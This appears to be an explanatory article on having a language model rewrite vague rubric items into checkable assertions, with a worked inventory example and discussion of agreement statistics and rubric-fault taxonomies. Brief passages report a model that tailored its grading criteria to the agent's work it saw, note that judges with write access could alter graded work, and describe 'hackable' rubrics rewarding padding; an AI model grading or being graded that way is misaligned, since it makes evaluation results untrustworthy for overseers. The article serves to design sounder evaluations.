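# Rewriting Vague Grading Rubrics as Verifiable Assertions with a Language Model

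## Rubrics, graders and what makes a grading question vague

A rubric is a grading sheet that lists what counts in a piece of work and usually describes good and poor performance on each point. *A review of rubric use in higher education* says educators commonly use a similar definition. Each question or requirement on the sheet is a rubric item. *AutoSCORE*, by Wang, Ding and colleagues, uses a school science rubric as its example. A student earns three points for a valid conclusion about which plastic stretches most plus two ways to improve the experiment. A conclusion with one improvement earns two points, and so do two improvements with no conclusion.

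Rubric items are often vague. For example, "Is the calculation correct?" does not specify which calculation to check, what data it should use, or how close the answer must be. A language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) with access to the source data can replace the item with an assertion, which is a statement about the response that a grader can mark true or false from stated evidence. One such assertion is that the response gives a total annual benefit of £275,000. This leaves graders much less to disagree about, but the assertion may test something narrower than the question's writer intended.

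### Why open-ended work gets a rubric, and who grades it

For some tasks, a short program can check whether an AI system succeeded, because the answer is a single number or the code either runs or fails. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) calls tasks with no such exact check "non-verifiable". Much professional work is non-verifiable in this sense. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. One question asks for a model of a $6 billion acquisition by the health-data company IQVIA. A full answer projects three years of cash flow, adds the cost of new debt and calculates the return on the investment. Two good analysts would write it up differently, so there is no single text to compare a response with. The rubric for that question is a list of 49 assertions, starting with the target company's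 base-year revenue. The benchmark's 120 expert-level questions average about 45 assertions each.

Such a rubric is analytic: the grader scores each item separately. With a holistic rubric, the grader gives one overall score. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer analytic rubrics, partly because a strong impression of one item is less likely to affect the other scores, and partly because separate scores show which items graders cannot agree on. The answer to an item may be yes or no, a place on an ordered scale, or an unordered category. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) uses yes or no, arguing that human annotators can reproduce such labels, whereas a graded scale needs its own design and far more subjective calibration.

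A grader is anyone or anything that applies a rubric. Experts are the traditional graders, and researchers still test other graders against their marks. In RiceChem, a data set that Rao and Callison-Burch use, human graders marked 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions against 27 yes/no criteria. But experts are slow and expensive, and their marks are not perfectly consistent. In *Scoring Rubric Development*, Moskal and Leydens (2000) mention that a teacher's marks shift with tiredness, mood, and knowledge of whose paper it is.

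Developers therefore often have a language model do the grading, which is known as "LLM-as-a-judge". *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from rubric-guided grading because a model judge typically works from implicit criteria, while a rubric makes them explicit. Some developers use a panel of models. Shaik and colleagues have three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, grade each assertion independently and take the majority verdict. A majority vote can correct for one model's quirks but not for an error that all three share, and Shaik and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared their panel's verdicts with those of human graders.

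### Converter and judge

A language model can act as a converter, which rewrites rubric items into assertions before grading begins, or as a judge, which marks a response against the finished assertions. The converter needs the source data and runs once per task, while the judge needs the response and runs again for each new one. If the converter writes a wrong figure into an assertion, the error affects the grading of every response checked against it, whereas a judge that misreads a response gets one verdict wrong.

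Shaik and colleagues keep the two stages strictly separate, though domain experts rather than a model wrote their assertions. Their judges see the question, the response and one assertion, but never the source document. The experts have already established what is true, so the judge only has to decide whether the response states it.

Authors use "verifier" for both jobs, which is confusing. In *Rubricon* (2026), the verifier is a judge, because it receives a response and a single criterion and returns 0 or 1. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) uses the word for a more active judge that opens files and recomputes figures. The "LLM-as-a-verifier" in *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of AI agents that handle customer accounts by voice, is also a judge. It reads the transcript and the record of the agent's actions and checks them against explicit values and tolerances (the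 stated margins within which a number counts as correct).

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses "verifiers" to mean the rubrics themselves. An agent explores a software repository and then writes a checklist for grading proposed changes to the code. The agent is close to a converter, except that it writes its items from scratch instead of rewriting vague ones. Raghavendra and colleagues found that this exploration was essential for criteria that were unambiguous and specific to the code. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), the verifier is neither a converter nor a grader. It inspects programming problems that another model has rewritten and scores, among other things, whether each rewrite still sets the same task. Because the word has several meanings, the safest way to tell what a "verifier" does is to look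 at what goes into the model and what comes out.

### A distributor's inventory and one vague item

The example used throughout is a task that Shaik and colleagues include in the instructions to their judge models to show how to mark an assertion. A mid-sized British distributor holds 60 days of inventory and delivers 87% of its orders on time and in full. Management wants to cut inventory to 45 days and raise the delivery rate to 92%. The task assumes that the inventory is worth £5 million on average, that capital costs 10% a year, and that better forecasting will improve on-time delivery by 3 percentage points. The AI system has to calculate the annual working capital saving from the smaller inventory, the extra revenue from better delivery at £50,000 per percentage point, and the sum of the two as the total annual benefit.

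Suppose the grading sheet for this task contained the item "Is the calculation correct?" This item is hypothetical, and the benchmark uses a specific assertion instead. The question leaves at least four things unspecified.

The most obvious ambiguity is which figure the grader should check. The task has three parts, and even the first has two candidates: the one-off £1.25 million of capital that the company frees by holding less stock, and the yearly saving from not having to finance it, which is a tenth of that. It is also unclear which inputs to use. Management's target is a gain of five points in on-time delivery, but the assumptions attribute only three to the forecasting work, and a hurried reader could use either number. The acceptable level of rounding is unclear too. A benefit of "roughly £0.3 million" is precise enough for a board meeting but perhaps not for an accounts exam. Finally,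 the item gives no guidance on how to grade a response that follows the right method but makes one slip.

Three imagined graders could mark the same response differently. The response reports an inventory saving of £125,000 a year, multiplies five points of on-time delivery by £50,000 to get £250,000, and gives a total of £375,000. The first grader takes "calculation" to mean arithmetic and marks yes, because the multiplication and the sum are right. The second marks no, because the total is not the £275,000 that the benchmark's own assertion requires. The third sees a sound method with one misread input and gives half a mark. Some schemes allow half marks. For example, *HelloBench* (2024), a test of long-form writing, gives its judge model yes/no questions but lets it award 0.5 when a response meets several requirements and the overall verdict is unclear.

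None of the three has been careless. They have answered different questions, and teaching them more arithmetic would not bring them together.

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* contains a two-part test for programming problems that also fits grading questions well. A statement is unambiguous if a careful reader could arrive at only one reasonable interpretation, and complete if it includes every piece of information the reader needs. "Is the calculation correct?" is neither unambiguous nor complete, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. "Does the response give the correct total annual benefit?" specifies which figure is meant, but the grader still has no value to compare it with.

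Vagueness usually comes from words such as "correct", which refer to a standard that the author of the item knows and the grader may not. Shaik and colleagues found this problem when reviewing rubrics written by their own experts. One item read "Defines attack surface properly", a phrase from computer security. It made sense beside the reference answer but was impossible to check without it. They revised the item to include the definition, which is that any device that can log in to the organisation's resources is part of its attack surface. Moskal and Leydens observe a similar problem among teachers, who sometimes realise only during scoring that they have criteria the rubric does not state.

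An assertion can be hard to satisfy without being vague. One assertion for the IQVIA question requires the response to give interest of about $141 million, based on the company's own average interest rate and the average debt balance. Finding that figure takes work, but the assertion leaves little doubt about what the response must contain, and a judge with no training in finance could mark it.

### Reliability and validity

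Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent gradings of the same response give the same result. Moskal and Leydens distinguish agreement between two raters from the consistency of one rater at different times, and a rubric can fall short on either. Validity is how well a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. The three graders of the distributor task have a reliability problem, which a more precise item would probably fix.

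It would not necessarily make the scores valid as well. Moskal and Leydens illustrate this with a mathematics exercise in which two girls disagree about how many numbers lie between 3.4 and 3.5, and the student has to decide who is right and explain why. A teacher could grade the explanations on spelling and sentence structure, with rules so clear that every rater would award the same marks. The scores would be very reliable, but the teacher would learn almost nothing from them about the students' mathematics.

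A valid assessment has to be reliable, because if two graders give the same response very different scores, at least one of the scores is a poor measure of its quality. A reliable assessment can still be consistently wrong. The £275,000 assertion has a mild form of this weakness. Graders will nearly always agree on whether a response contains the figure, but a response could reach it through two errors that cancel out. Moskal and Leydens say that an isolated correct answer is not convincing evidence of the reasoning behind it, and they advise grading the explanation as well when the teacher wants to assess reasoning.

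### Measuring agreement: κ and α

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of items on which two graders agree. It flatters them, because two people who marked at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains the formula for κ by dividing the graders' agreements into those reached by luck and those reached from knowledge. κ is the share of cases on which the graders agreed after the lucky agreements are removed from both the number of agreements and the total number of cases. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

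Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 items and each passes 60 of them:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Grader A fails | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 80 items, so observed agreement is 0.80. If each had passed 60% of the items at random, both would have passed an item with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both would have failed it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52, and κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48, or about 0.58.

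The correction depends heavily on how lopsided the marks are. If both graders had passed 90 of the 100 items and still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.82 and κ about −0.11. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a hospital checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. One item had 97% agreement but a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's for more than two raters) of 0.027, because almost every answer was the same. Researchers often call values above 0.6 "substantial", following a scale by Landis and Koch, but Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, warn against fixed cut-offs for this reason. Comparing κ across studies has the same problem. For rubrics, it is best to report raw agreement and the pass rate alongside κ, especially for assertions that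 nearly every response satisfies.

Krippendorff's alpha (α) works with any number of graders, whereas Cohen's κ is limited to two. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the graders' actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. As with κ, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. In a small example from Krippendorff (2011), *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, two observers agree on six out of ten items, but α is only 0.095.

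α also allows for ordered scales, where a 3 against a 4 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 4. Krippendorff shows the difference with four observers and twelve units. Treating the scores as mere labels gives an α of 0.743, and treating them as ranks gives 0.815. Seven of the 48 possible scores in that example are missing, which α tolerates as long as at least two observers have scored a unit. Zapf and colleagues tested this tolerance in simulations. With half of the ratings deleted at random, α stayed within 1% of its true value, while Fleiss' kappa, which has to discard every incomplete case, was off by more than 20%. Gaps of this kind are common when language models grade, since a judge may be allowed to abstain; in Rao and Callison-Burch's software it can return "cannot assess" in place of a verdict.

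### From classroom rubrics to checkable claims

Teachers used rubrics to make marking more consistent long before language models existed. Wang and colleagues cite Jonsson and Svingby's 2007 review of scoring rubrics for the finding that rubrics can improve agreement between human raters. *A review of rubric use in higher education* more cautiously reports that rubrics can lead to "a relatively common interpretation" of student work, and calls for more rigorous methods and more attention to validity. To fix vague items in classroom rubrics, Moskal and Leydens recommend that several teachers score the same sample of responses, discuss where they differ and revise the rubric, which they describe as time-consuming.

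The idea of breaking text into checkable pieces arose separately in research on the factual accuracy of language models' output. Sewon Min and colleagues introduced *FActScore* (2023), which splits a long passage into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculates what share of them a chosen knowledge source supports. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the assumptions behind the score: there is no debate over whether the source supports a fact, every fact counts equally, and the source does not contradict itself.

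Shaik and colleagues name FActScore as a forerunner, but FActScore takes its statements from the response under test. It can therefore catch false claims but not omissions, so a model that writes less may score higher. A rubric's assertions come from what a good answer should contain, so a response loses marks for whatever it leaves out.

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) brought yes/no checklists to model judges. It replaced ratings from 1 to 5 on broad qualities such as fluency, where different models gave very different scores. People divide each quality into narrower parts and write a question for each, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" A language model then adds more questions and filters out those that overlap or are irrelevant. Other models answer the questions, and the score is the share of yes answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75. Agreement between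 judge models rose markedly. Lee and colleagues had people choose the narrower parts because a model given that task drifted from the benchmark's definitions and mixed up coherence with fluency, an early sign that a model rewriting a rubric can change what the rubric measures.

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) later described a case in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed less with human graders when it had a checklist than when it had none. The task was only to identify the programming language of a short piece of code, but the checklist item required the response to point out that the "printf" function is characteristic of C.

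CheckEval's spelling question can be used to grade any text and can be written without data. The £275,000 assertion applies to only one task, and a person or program has to calculate the figure before grading can start.

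## Finding the rubric items that need rewriting

The first step in converting a grading sheet is to decide, for each item, whether to keep it, rewrite it, split it, merge it with another, delete it, or leave it to human judgment. Some items are already checkable, some repeat each other or test nothing useful, and a few concern matters of taste that no source data can settle. Sorting the items first also avoids calculating expected answers for items that will be dropped.

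### The review loop of the Office Comprehension Benchmark

Shaik and colleagues found that their domain experts reliably wrote correct answers but needed several attempts to turn them into assertions that a model could mark. They put every rubric through a loop with three steps:

1. A language model checked each draft assertion against a list of eight known faults. It returned a flag for each fault it found, with a brief justification.
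2. A domain expert, either the rubric's author or a peer, examined each flagged assertion and chose to keep it, modify it, split it, merge it with another, or delete it.
3. An independent reviewer ran the model's check again on the revised rubric and resolved any remaining flags.

Rubrics typically needed two or three rounds to settle.

Experts decided whether to change the assertions that the model flagged. Shaik and colleagues write that the flags "served only to prioritize human review", and an expert who thought a flag was a false alarm kept the assertion. Without that option, every false alarm would lead to an edit of a sound item. This review protects less well against faults that the model misses, since the experts' decisions concerned the flagged assertions. Shaik and colleagues acknowledge that the finished assertions are not perfect.

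The eight faults, with examples from the benchmark's own drafts, are:

| Fault | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Two assertions that both require the response to cite entry ID.RA-09 of a cybersecurity framework | One of the two |
| Compound | Carbon dioxide injection counts less as carbon removal because storage may be shorter and because its usual purpose is to recover more oil and gas | Two assertions, one for each reason |
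| Mergeable | One assertion that untrusted devices should have view-only access, and another that unmanaged devices should | One assertion about "untrusted or unmanaged devices" |
| Ambiguous | "States downloads should be blocked" | Specifies sensitive documents, and devices that do not comply with policy |
| Broad | "States the board's structure can limit the CEO's power" | Describes the board (the CEO and two private investors) and how it can still balance the CEO's influence |
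| Structural | "Presents technical recommendations as a list" | Deleted |
| Prompt-restating | "States there are three members on the Board currently" | Deleted, because the question gives the number |
| Inappropriate example | Sets a goal of raising self-sufficiency among a programme's participants from 18% to 35% over five years | Accepts any concrete, measurable family-level goal with targets and a timeframe |

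Only the ambiguous and broad assertions are vague. "Defines attack surface properly", for example, was ambiguous. A broad assertion is clear enough to grade, but a superficial response passes it as easily as a good one.

Adding detail does not fix every item. The assertion about self-sufficiency was too specific because it required one particular illustration when many would have worked. A converter told only to make items more precise would probably leave it unchanged or make it worse.

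The rule about structural assertions is debatable. Shaik and colleagues deleted them all because, in their view, presentation requirements belong in the prompt. That makes sense when the question leaves the format open, but if the question asks for a table, the table is part of the answer. A structural requirement also remains in the benchmark's instructions to its judges. The full wording of the £275,000 assertion begins "In the Conclusion, state that", yet the worked example counts it as true for a response that has no conclusion section.

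### RIFT, a taxonomy of rubric failures

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general list of faults, the Rubric Failure mode Taxonomy. Three experts examined 85 rubrics in four batches, drawn from five collections, two written by people and three by language models. The experts first wrote free-form critiques of the first batch, and GPT-5.2 used these to propose an initial set of categories. They then labelled each batch with the current categories, noted faults that fitted none of them, and revised the list together. They stopped when further rubrics revealed no new faults.

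The result has eight categories. Several match faults in the Office Comprehension list: bundled requirements (which Qi and colleagues call non-atomic), redundant criteria, and criteria misaligned with the task or too rigid. Others apply to the whole rubric, which may omit something the task requires, give good and bad responses nearly the same score, or be "hackable", meaning that padding a response can earn top marks.

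The most useful distinction for a converter is between the remaining two categories, subjective and ungrounded. A subjective criterion relies on a word such as "clear" or "professional" without defining it. An ungrounded criterion concerns something with a knowable answer but gives the grader no expected answer, tolerance or procedure for checking it. Qi and colleagues give the example of a task to calculate the totals of 30 invoices, with the rubric "10 pts: Totals are correct." The wording is easy to understand and the correct totals exist, but the grader does not have them. "Is the calculation correct?" has the same fault. A converter can repair an ungrounded item with source data, but somebody has to decide what the word in a subjective item should mean.

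In a final round of labelling, pairs of expert annotators working from written decision rules agreed on 87% of labels, with a mean κ of 0.64. For individual faults, κ ranged from 0.54 for non-atomic to 0.86 for low signal, the label for rubrics that barely separate good responses from bad. It was 0.59 for subjective and 0.73 for ungrounded. Annotators agreed 86.7% of the time on each of non-atomic, subjective and ungrounded, so the differences in κ between those three reflect how often they used each label.

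Qi and colleagues also tested whether a model could do the labelling, by giving GPT-5.2 the taxonomy and comparing its labels with the experts' on 50 further rubrics. They measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of the model's flags that are right with the share of real faults it finds (1 is perfect). The model scored 0.86 on subjective wording, 0.75 on misaligned or rigid criteria, 0.64 on non-atomic ones, 0.44 on ungrounded ones and 0 on hackable rubrics.

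The model's 0.86 for subjective wording may be only slightly better than the score from flagging every rubric. The experts had found subjective wording in 53% of the human-written rubrics and 87% of the model-written ones. If 70% of the test rubrics had the fault, a program that flagged them all would score 0.82. For ungrounded criteria, the model scored only 0.44. Between 42% and 47% of rubrics had that fault, so flagging all of them would score about 0.6. The model was therefore poor at detecting the fault that a converter with source data is best able to repair.

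Qi and colleagues got better results from a statistical signal, the variation in a rubric's total score across four responses that one model wrote to the same task. High variation identified ungrounded rubrics with an F1 of 0.72, although they chose the cut-off on the same rubrics they tested it on, which inflates the score. A later version of the paper describes an experiment with single faults planted in good rubrics. A strong language model named the planted fault correctly 56.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance, while a simple classifier using 17 measurements of the rubric reached 75.0%.

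### Why an expert should make the decision

The case for leaving the decision to a person is even stronger in medicine. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) used five language models to look for RIFT faults in HealthBench Professional, a benchmark with 1,135 criteria written by physicians. One model flagged 11.4% of the criteria as non-atomic and another flagged 29.6%. The models barely agreed on which criteria were faulty, with an average κ between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the fault. But their κ was between 0.74 and 0.88 when they used the criteria to grade responses, so models can evidently grade consistently without agreeing on whether the criteria are good.

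Whether to split a bundled criterion depends on what its author meant. Dixit and Hosseini split bundled criteria into equally weighted parts and graded the same responses again. Splitting criteria that required "at least one of" several things lowered scores on the affected conversations by about 8 points in two set-ups and by 15.9 in a third. Splitting criteria that required "all of" several things raised scores by 18.9 points, because responses could now earn partial credit. For criteria that deduct points, the effects reverse.

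A physician who lists three acceptable treatments may want the response to name any one of them. If so, splitting the criterion into three penalises a good answer. Dixit and Hosseini accept that the physician may have intended the bundled form, and say that only clinicians can judge which scoring better reflects quality.

Merging carries the opposite risk, because the Office Comprehension instructions allow a judge to pass a response that satisfies one side of an "or". After the merger in the table above, a response that restricts untrusted devices but never mentions unmanaged ones could earn full credit, whereas before it would have met only one of two assertions. It is safer to merge items only when they require the same thing, or to write "both" where both matter.

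### How many items are unverifiable?

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* audited 300 items from existing benchmarks before building RuVerBench, its own test of judge models. Most were directly verifiable. The main problem was the lack of a fixed reference, as when an item requires the "most up-to-date" information without giving a source or date that defines it. The paper excluded items that called for a subjective preference, depended on missing outside information, combined several independent conditions, or could not be labeled from the available evidence. It removed about 6% of the source items as ambiguous or unverifiable.

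That is probably low for ordinary grading sheets, because people had already validated the items in the source benchmarks. It is compatible with the RIFT figures, in which over 40% of rubrics contained something ungrounded, because Qi and colleagues labelled whole rubrics and a single bad item was enough for a rubric to get the label. If 6% of items were faulty, independently of each other, about 71% of rubrics with 20 items would contain at least one.

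RuVerBench could drop such items because its purpose was to test judges, and any large set of checkable items would do. But someone grading a market report still needs to check that its prices are current. It is better to specify a date in the item, such as "the price as of 30 June", so that the converter can look up the price.

### Finding vague items from disagreement

Another way to find suspect items is to have several judges mark the same responses and see where they split. This requires no list of faults. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, turn the idea into a score they call measurability. In its simplest form:

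measurability = (1 + number of responses on which all judges agree) / (2 + number of responses marked)

The added 1 and 2 prevent an item from getting a perfect score based on only one or two responses. Suppose three judges mark ten responses against an item. If they all agree on nine of them, measurability is 10/12, or 0.83. If they agree on eight, it is 0.75. A threshold of 0.80, the strictest that Chen and colleagues tried, would keep the first item and remove the second.

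The score replaces a stricter rule, which kept an item only if the judges agreed on every response. Chen and colleagues show why that rule discards good items. If each of three judges independently makes errors 4.5% of the time, all three agree on a given response with probability 0.955³ + 0.045³, or about 0.87. They agree on all of 10 responses with probability 0.87¹⁰, or about 25%, and on all of 20 with probability of about 6%, so an item could fail simply because it was tested on more responses.

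On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, filtering by measurability raised agreement (κ) between the judges' majority verdict and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. On two groups of finance tasks, κ rose from 0.851 to 0.971 and from 0.883 to 0.973. The finance figures are weaker evidence because a language model produced the labels, so they show only that the judges, which are also models, agree with it.

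Filtering removed more than half of the items in both finance groups, leaving 286 of 624 in the larger and 81 of 195 in the smaller. The filtered rubrics therefore cover less of what their writers wanted to assess, and the higher κ describes only the remaining items. Filtering also did not remove a bias that the judges shared. On JudgmentBench they gave a pass in 55.6% to 62.9% of cases, whereas the human labels were positive in 47.1%. A mistake that all the judges share can also make a poor item look measurable. The method needs at least three judges, and Chen and colleagues saw no extra gain on two benchmarks where they had only two judges.

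Discarding contested items is the wrong default when they are important. Rao and Callison-Burch found a disagreement rate of 27.9% for criteria about critical analysis, compared with 21.5% overall. A filter would tend to remove these criteria disproportionately, including some that cover the qualities hardest to check. The rate for quantitative criteria was even higher, at 36.7%, but it rests on only 30 judgments. It would otherwise be encouraging for conversion, since source data can settle disagreements about numbers. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keyword and caution that their figures do not show that rewriting would help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure that rewrites the most contested clauses instead of discarding them.

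Graders can also disagree about an item that isn't vague. *Exposía* (2026), a study of academic writing and peer feedback, traces low agreement to several causes. Some criteria concern rare errors, so most marks are the same and α can fall below zero. On another criterion, one group of raters was stricter than the other, which rewriting the item would not fix. Only some cases were due to wording, as when raters had to say whether a proposal's methodology was available and found only a very short list. Comparing the graders' pass rates and reading the responses they disagree on can help show whether an item is vague before it is rewritten.

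Agreement among judges also does not prove that an item is sound. An item that checks whether a response says the board has three members is useless, yet any panel of judges would agree on it. Disagreement among judges therefore works best alongside a check for known faults.

### When an item should stay subjective

When two experts have the same source data but mark an item differently, the item needs rewriting if a missing fact or definition would resolve the disagreement. If they know the same facts and differ only in what they prefer, there is no expected answer for the converter to find.

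*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its rubrics. The benchmark has 203 research tasks from everyday life and work. Expert annotators wrote 4,014 rubric items for them, each labelled "objective" or "subjective". Whether a response gives the right subscription price is objective, while a preference about style is subjective. The guidelines favour objective items and, where a preference is unavoidable, limit it to optional aspects of the response. For recommendations, the items test whether the response compares the options and respects the user's constraints, so more than one choice can pass.

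An item labeled optional can still count heavily toward the score. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the judge receives the "nice to have" label, but the score uses a separate weight between 0 and 1 that an annotator assigns, so a subjective item with a weight of 0.9 would strongly influence the result whatever its label. Making preferences optional also suits research reports better than a speech or a letter of condolence, where the subjective quality may be what matters most. In those cases, the item should keep its full weight and go to a human grader.

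Some subjective items can be partly fixed by adding anchors. Under the RIFT rules, a criterion no longer counts as subjective once it has meaningful anchors, even if the word itself remains a little open. One RIFT anchor counts a response as clear if it defines the term and gives one example. An anchor is useful if the person who wrote the item agrees that it captures what they meant, so a converter should propose it to them before adopting it.

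### Sorting a grading sheet

Deletions and mergers should come first, because any work on the expected answers for those items would be wasted. Splitting comes next, followed by determining whether the source data can settle the remaining items. These steps can create new faults, so it is worth checking the items again afterwards. For instance, if a sheet already contains an assertion about the £125,000 inventory saving, splitting "Is the calculation correct?" will produce a second copy of it.

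The table applies these decisions to five invented entries for the distributor task.

| Sample entry | Problem | Can the source data settle it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "States that the company currently holds 60 days of inventory" | The question already gives the figure | Yes, but the answer would show nothing | Delete |
| "States a total annual benefit of £275,000" and "Reports a combined yearly gain of £275,000" | Both test the same figure | Yes | Merge into one |
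| "Is the calculation correct?" | Covers three figures and gives a value for none | Yes, for all three | Split into three, then rewrite each with its expected answer |
| "States that the smaller inventory saves £125,000 a year" | None | Yes, and the value is already there | Keep |
| "Would the explanation persuade the management team?" | Experts with the same facts may differ | No | Leave to human judgment |

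## Working out the expected answer from the source data

For the distributor task, "Is the calculation correct?" splits into three narrower questions: whether the response gives the right inventory saving, the right extra revenue and the right total. These questions don't yet include the expected values, so the converter has to work out each one from the source data.

Many criteria in professional rubrics depend on figures of this kind. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* sorts 2,464 expert-written criteria for investment-banking tasks by the main check each requires. For 21.2%, the grader has to recompute a figure from its inputs, and for another 16.2%, confirm that a number in the work matches one in the brief or the source data. A converter can do much of this before grading begins, but probably not all of it. If the task lets the respondent choose a growth rate, the correct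 valuation depends on that choice, so the converter can't calculate it without seeing the response.

### The conversion procedure

The steps below combine practices from several published systems.

1. The converter receives the task, the vague item, the source files and any reference answer (a solution that the task's author supplied). It does not receive the responses that the judge will grade.
2. It decides which result the item concerns and finds the inputs, noting the file, page or cell that each one comes from.
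3. It calculates the result with a short program, which anyone can rerun.
4. It compares the result with the reference answer and investigates any difference, without assuming that the reference is right.
5. It records the expected answer along with the sources, the formula and any assumptions.
6. If it cannot establish an answer, it drops the item or escalates it to a person.

The reason for withholding the responses comes from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which is about grading AI agents that operate a computer. When a single model call both wrote the rubric and scored the agent's work, the model tailored its criteria to what the agent had done. The fix was to write the rubric from the task alone.

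It is better to withhold the reference answer until the converter has finished its own calculation. A converter that already knows the answer can often find some formula that produces it, whether or not the formula is correct.

The converter should also have read-only access to the files. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* recommends this for judges, because a judge that can edit files could alter the work it is grading. A converter that can edit files could alter the source data. For example, if its script cleaned a spreadsheet and saved it under the same name, the inputs of every later calculation would change.

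### Solving the distributor task

Cutting inventory from 60 days to 45 removes a quarter of it. A quarter of £5 million is £1.25 million, and at a 10% cost of capital the company saves £125,000 a year by not having to finance it. The converter's record for the three questions could look like this:

| Question | Inputs, all from the task text | Calculation | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual inventory saving | £5 million of inventory; 60 days now and 45 planned; capital costs 10% a year | £5,000,000 × 15/60 × 10% | £125,000 |
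| Extra revenue from better delivery | Forecasting adds 3 percentage points; each point is worth £50,000 | 3 × £50,000 | £150,000 |
| Total annual benefit | The two results above | £125,000 + £150,000 | £275,000 |

These figures match the worked example that Shaik and colleagues give their judges.

Even this short calculation rests on assumptions, which should be recorded so that a reviewer can see why the answer is £275,000 and not some other defensible figure. One is that the company holds the lower inventory for a full year. Management plans to make the cut over the next 12 months, so if inventory fell evenly, the first year's saving would be half as large, or £62,500. Another is that extra revenue counts in full as a benefit. The task explicitly asks for the two results to be added together, though an accountant might object that the company has to buy the goods before it can sell them.

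The inputs are easy to find here because they are all in the task. The IQVIA acquisition question includes most of its inputs, but the interest rate is in the company's annual report. The converter would have to find the weighted average rate there, about 4.69%, and apply it to $3 billion of new debt to get the $141 million that the assertion requires.

### How a converter can get the answer wrong

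In a hypothetical case, a converter could take the delivery gain from management's target, a rise from 87% to 92%, and set the expected total at £375,000, making the same mistake as the response in the three-grader example. The judge would then pass that response and fail every correct one.

Rerunning the converter's program would not reveal the error, because 92 − 87 is 5 every time. In *DataPraxis*, Jia, Shi and colleagues (2026) tell an agent reviewing data analyses to rerun the analysis script, but they add that a reproducible result is not necessarily correct. The agent must also look for the strongest plausible objection to the conclusion.

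The record of sources is more useful for catching this error. If it reads "delivery gain: 5 points, from management's target", a reviewer who has the task open can see that the assumptions give 3. If the record contained only "£375,000", the reviewer would have to redo the calculation.

Longer calculations are riskier because one wrong input can make several expected answers wrong. In the IQVIA question, the target company has revenue of $1,500 million and earnings before interest, tax and depreciation of 28% of that, or $420 million. Subtracting depreciation of $30 million leaves $390 million. Tax at 25% is about $98 million, which leaves a profit of about $293 million. The benchmark has separate assertions for the $420 million, the $98 million and the $293 million. If a converter subtracted capital spending of $45 million instead of depreciation, it would get $94 million for tax and $281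 million for profit. Both figures fall inside the ranges that the benchmark allows, so this error would do little harm, but a larger one would make both assertions wrong.

*DAComp* (2025) measured how often errors spread in this way. In some of the benchmark's tasks, AI agents build data pipelines, chains of scripts that turn raw records into summary tables. When GPT-5 built a pipeline from scratch, its calculation errors came from an earlier stage about three times as often as from the stage where they appeared. Newer models probably make fewer errors overall, but checking the earliest inputs first still makes sense.

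### What DataPraxis tells its agents to do

DataPraxis is the closest published match to the procedure above. Jia and colleagues use it to generate data-analysis tasks, each with a rubric, for training AI agents. It ties each criterion to the data in much the same way, but a model drafts the criteria rather than rewriting a person's vague questions.

One agent writes the criteria. It receives the task, the data files, evidence from two other models' independent solutions, and candidate conclusions from the analysis that led to the task. It can read files and run commands but may not modify anything. It is instructed not to treat the candidate conclusions as "guaranteed truth", since they may be wrong. It has to drop any correctness criterion whose expected outcome it cannot establish.

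The instructions also bar the agent from getting around that requirement with a correctness criterion that accepts opposite answers, or one that a response can satisfy by being self-consistent or by giving any answer at all. "States a total annual benefit" would be such a criterion for the distributor task, since both £275,000 and £375,000 satisfy it.

For each criterion, the agent records what evidence to inspect, what satisfies the criterion, what violates it, and how confident it is. It also notes whether the criterion came from a candidate conclusion or from its own analysis. If more than 40% of the criteria came from candidate conclusions, a later step removes those with the lowest confidence.

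A second agent then checks each criterion by recomputing the claim from the data. It is not allowed to open the files that contain reference answers or to treat agreement between the two solutions as proof. It labels the expected outcome as verified, refuted, over-specified (the criterion requires an arbitrary exact value or ranking) or unverifiable (the data are not enough to determine whether the claim is true).

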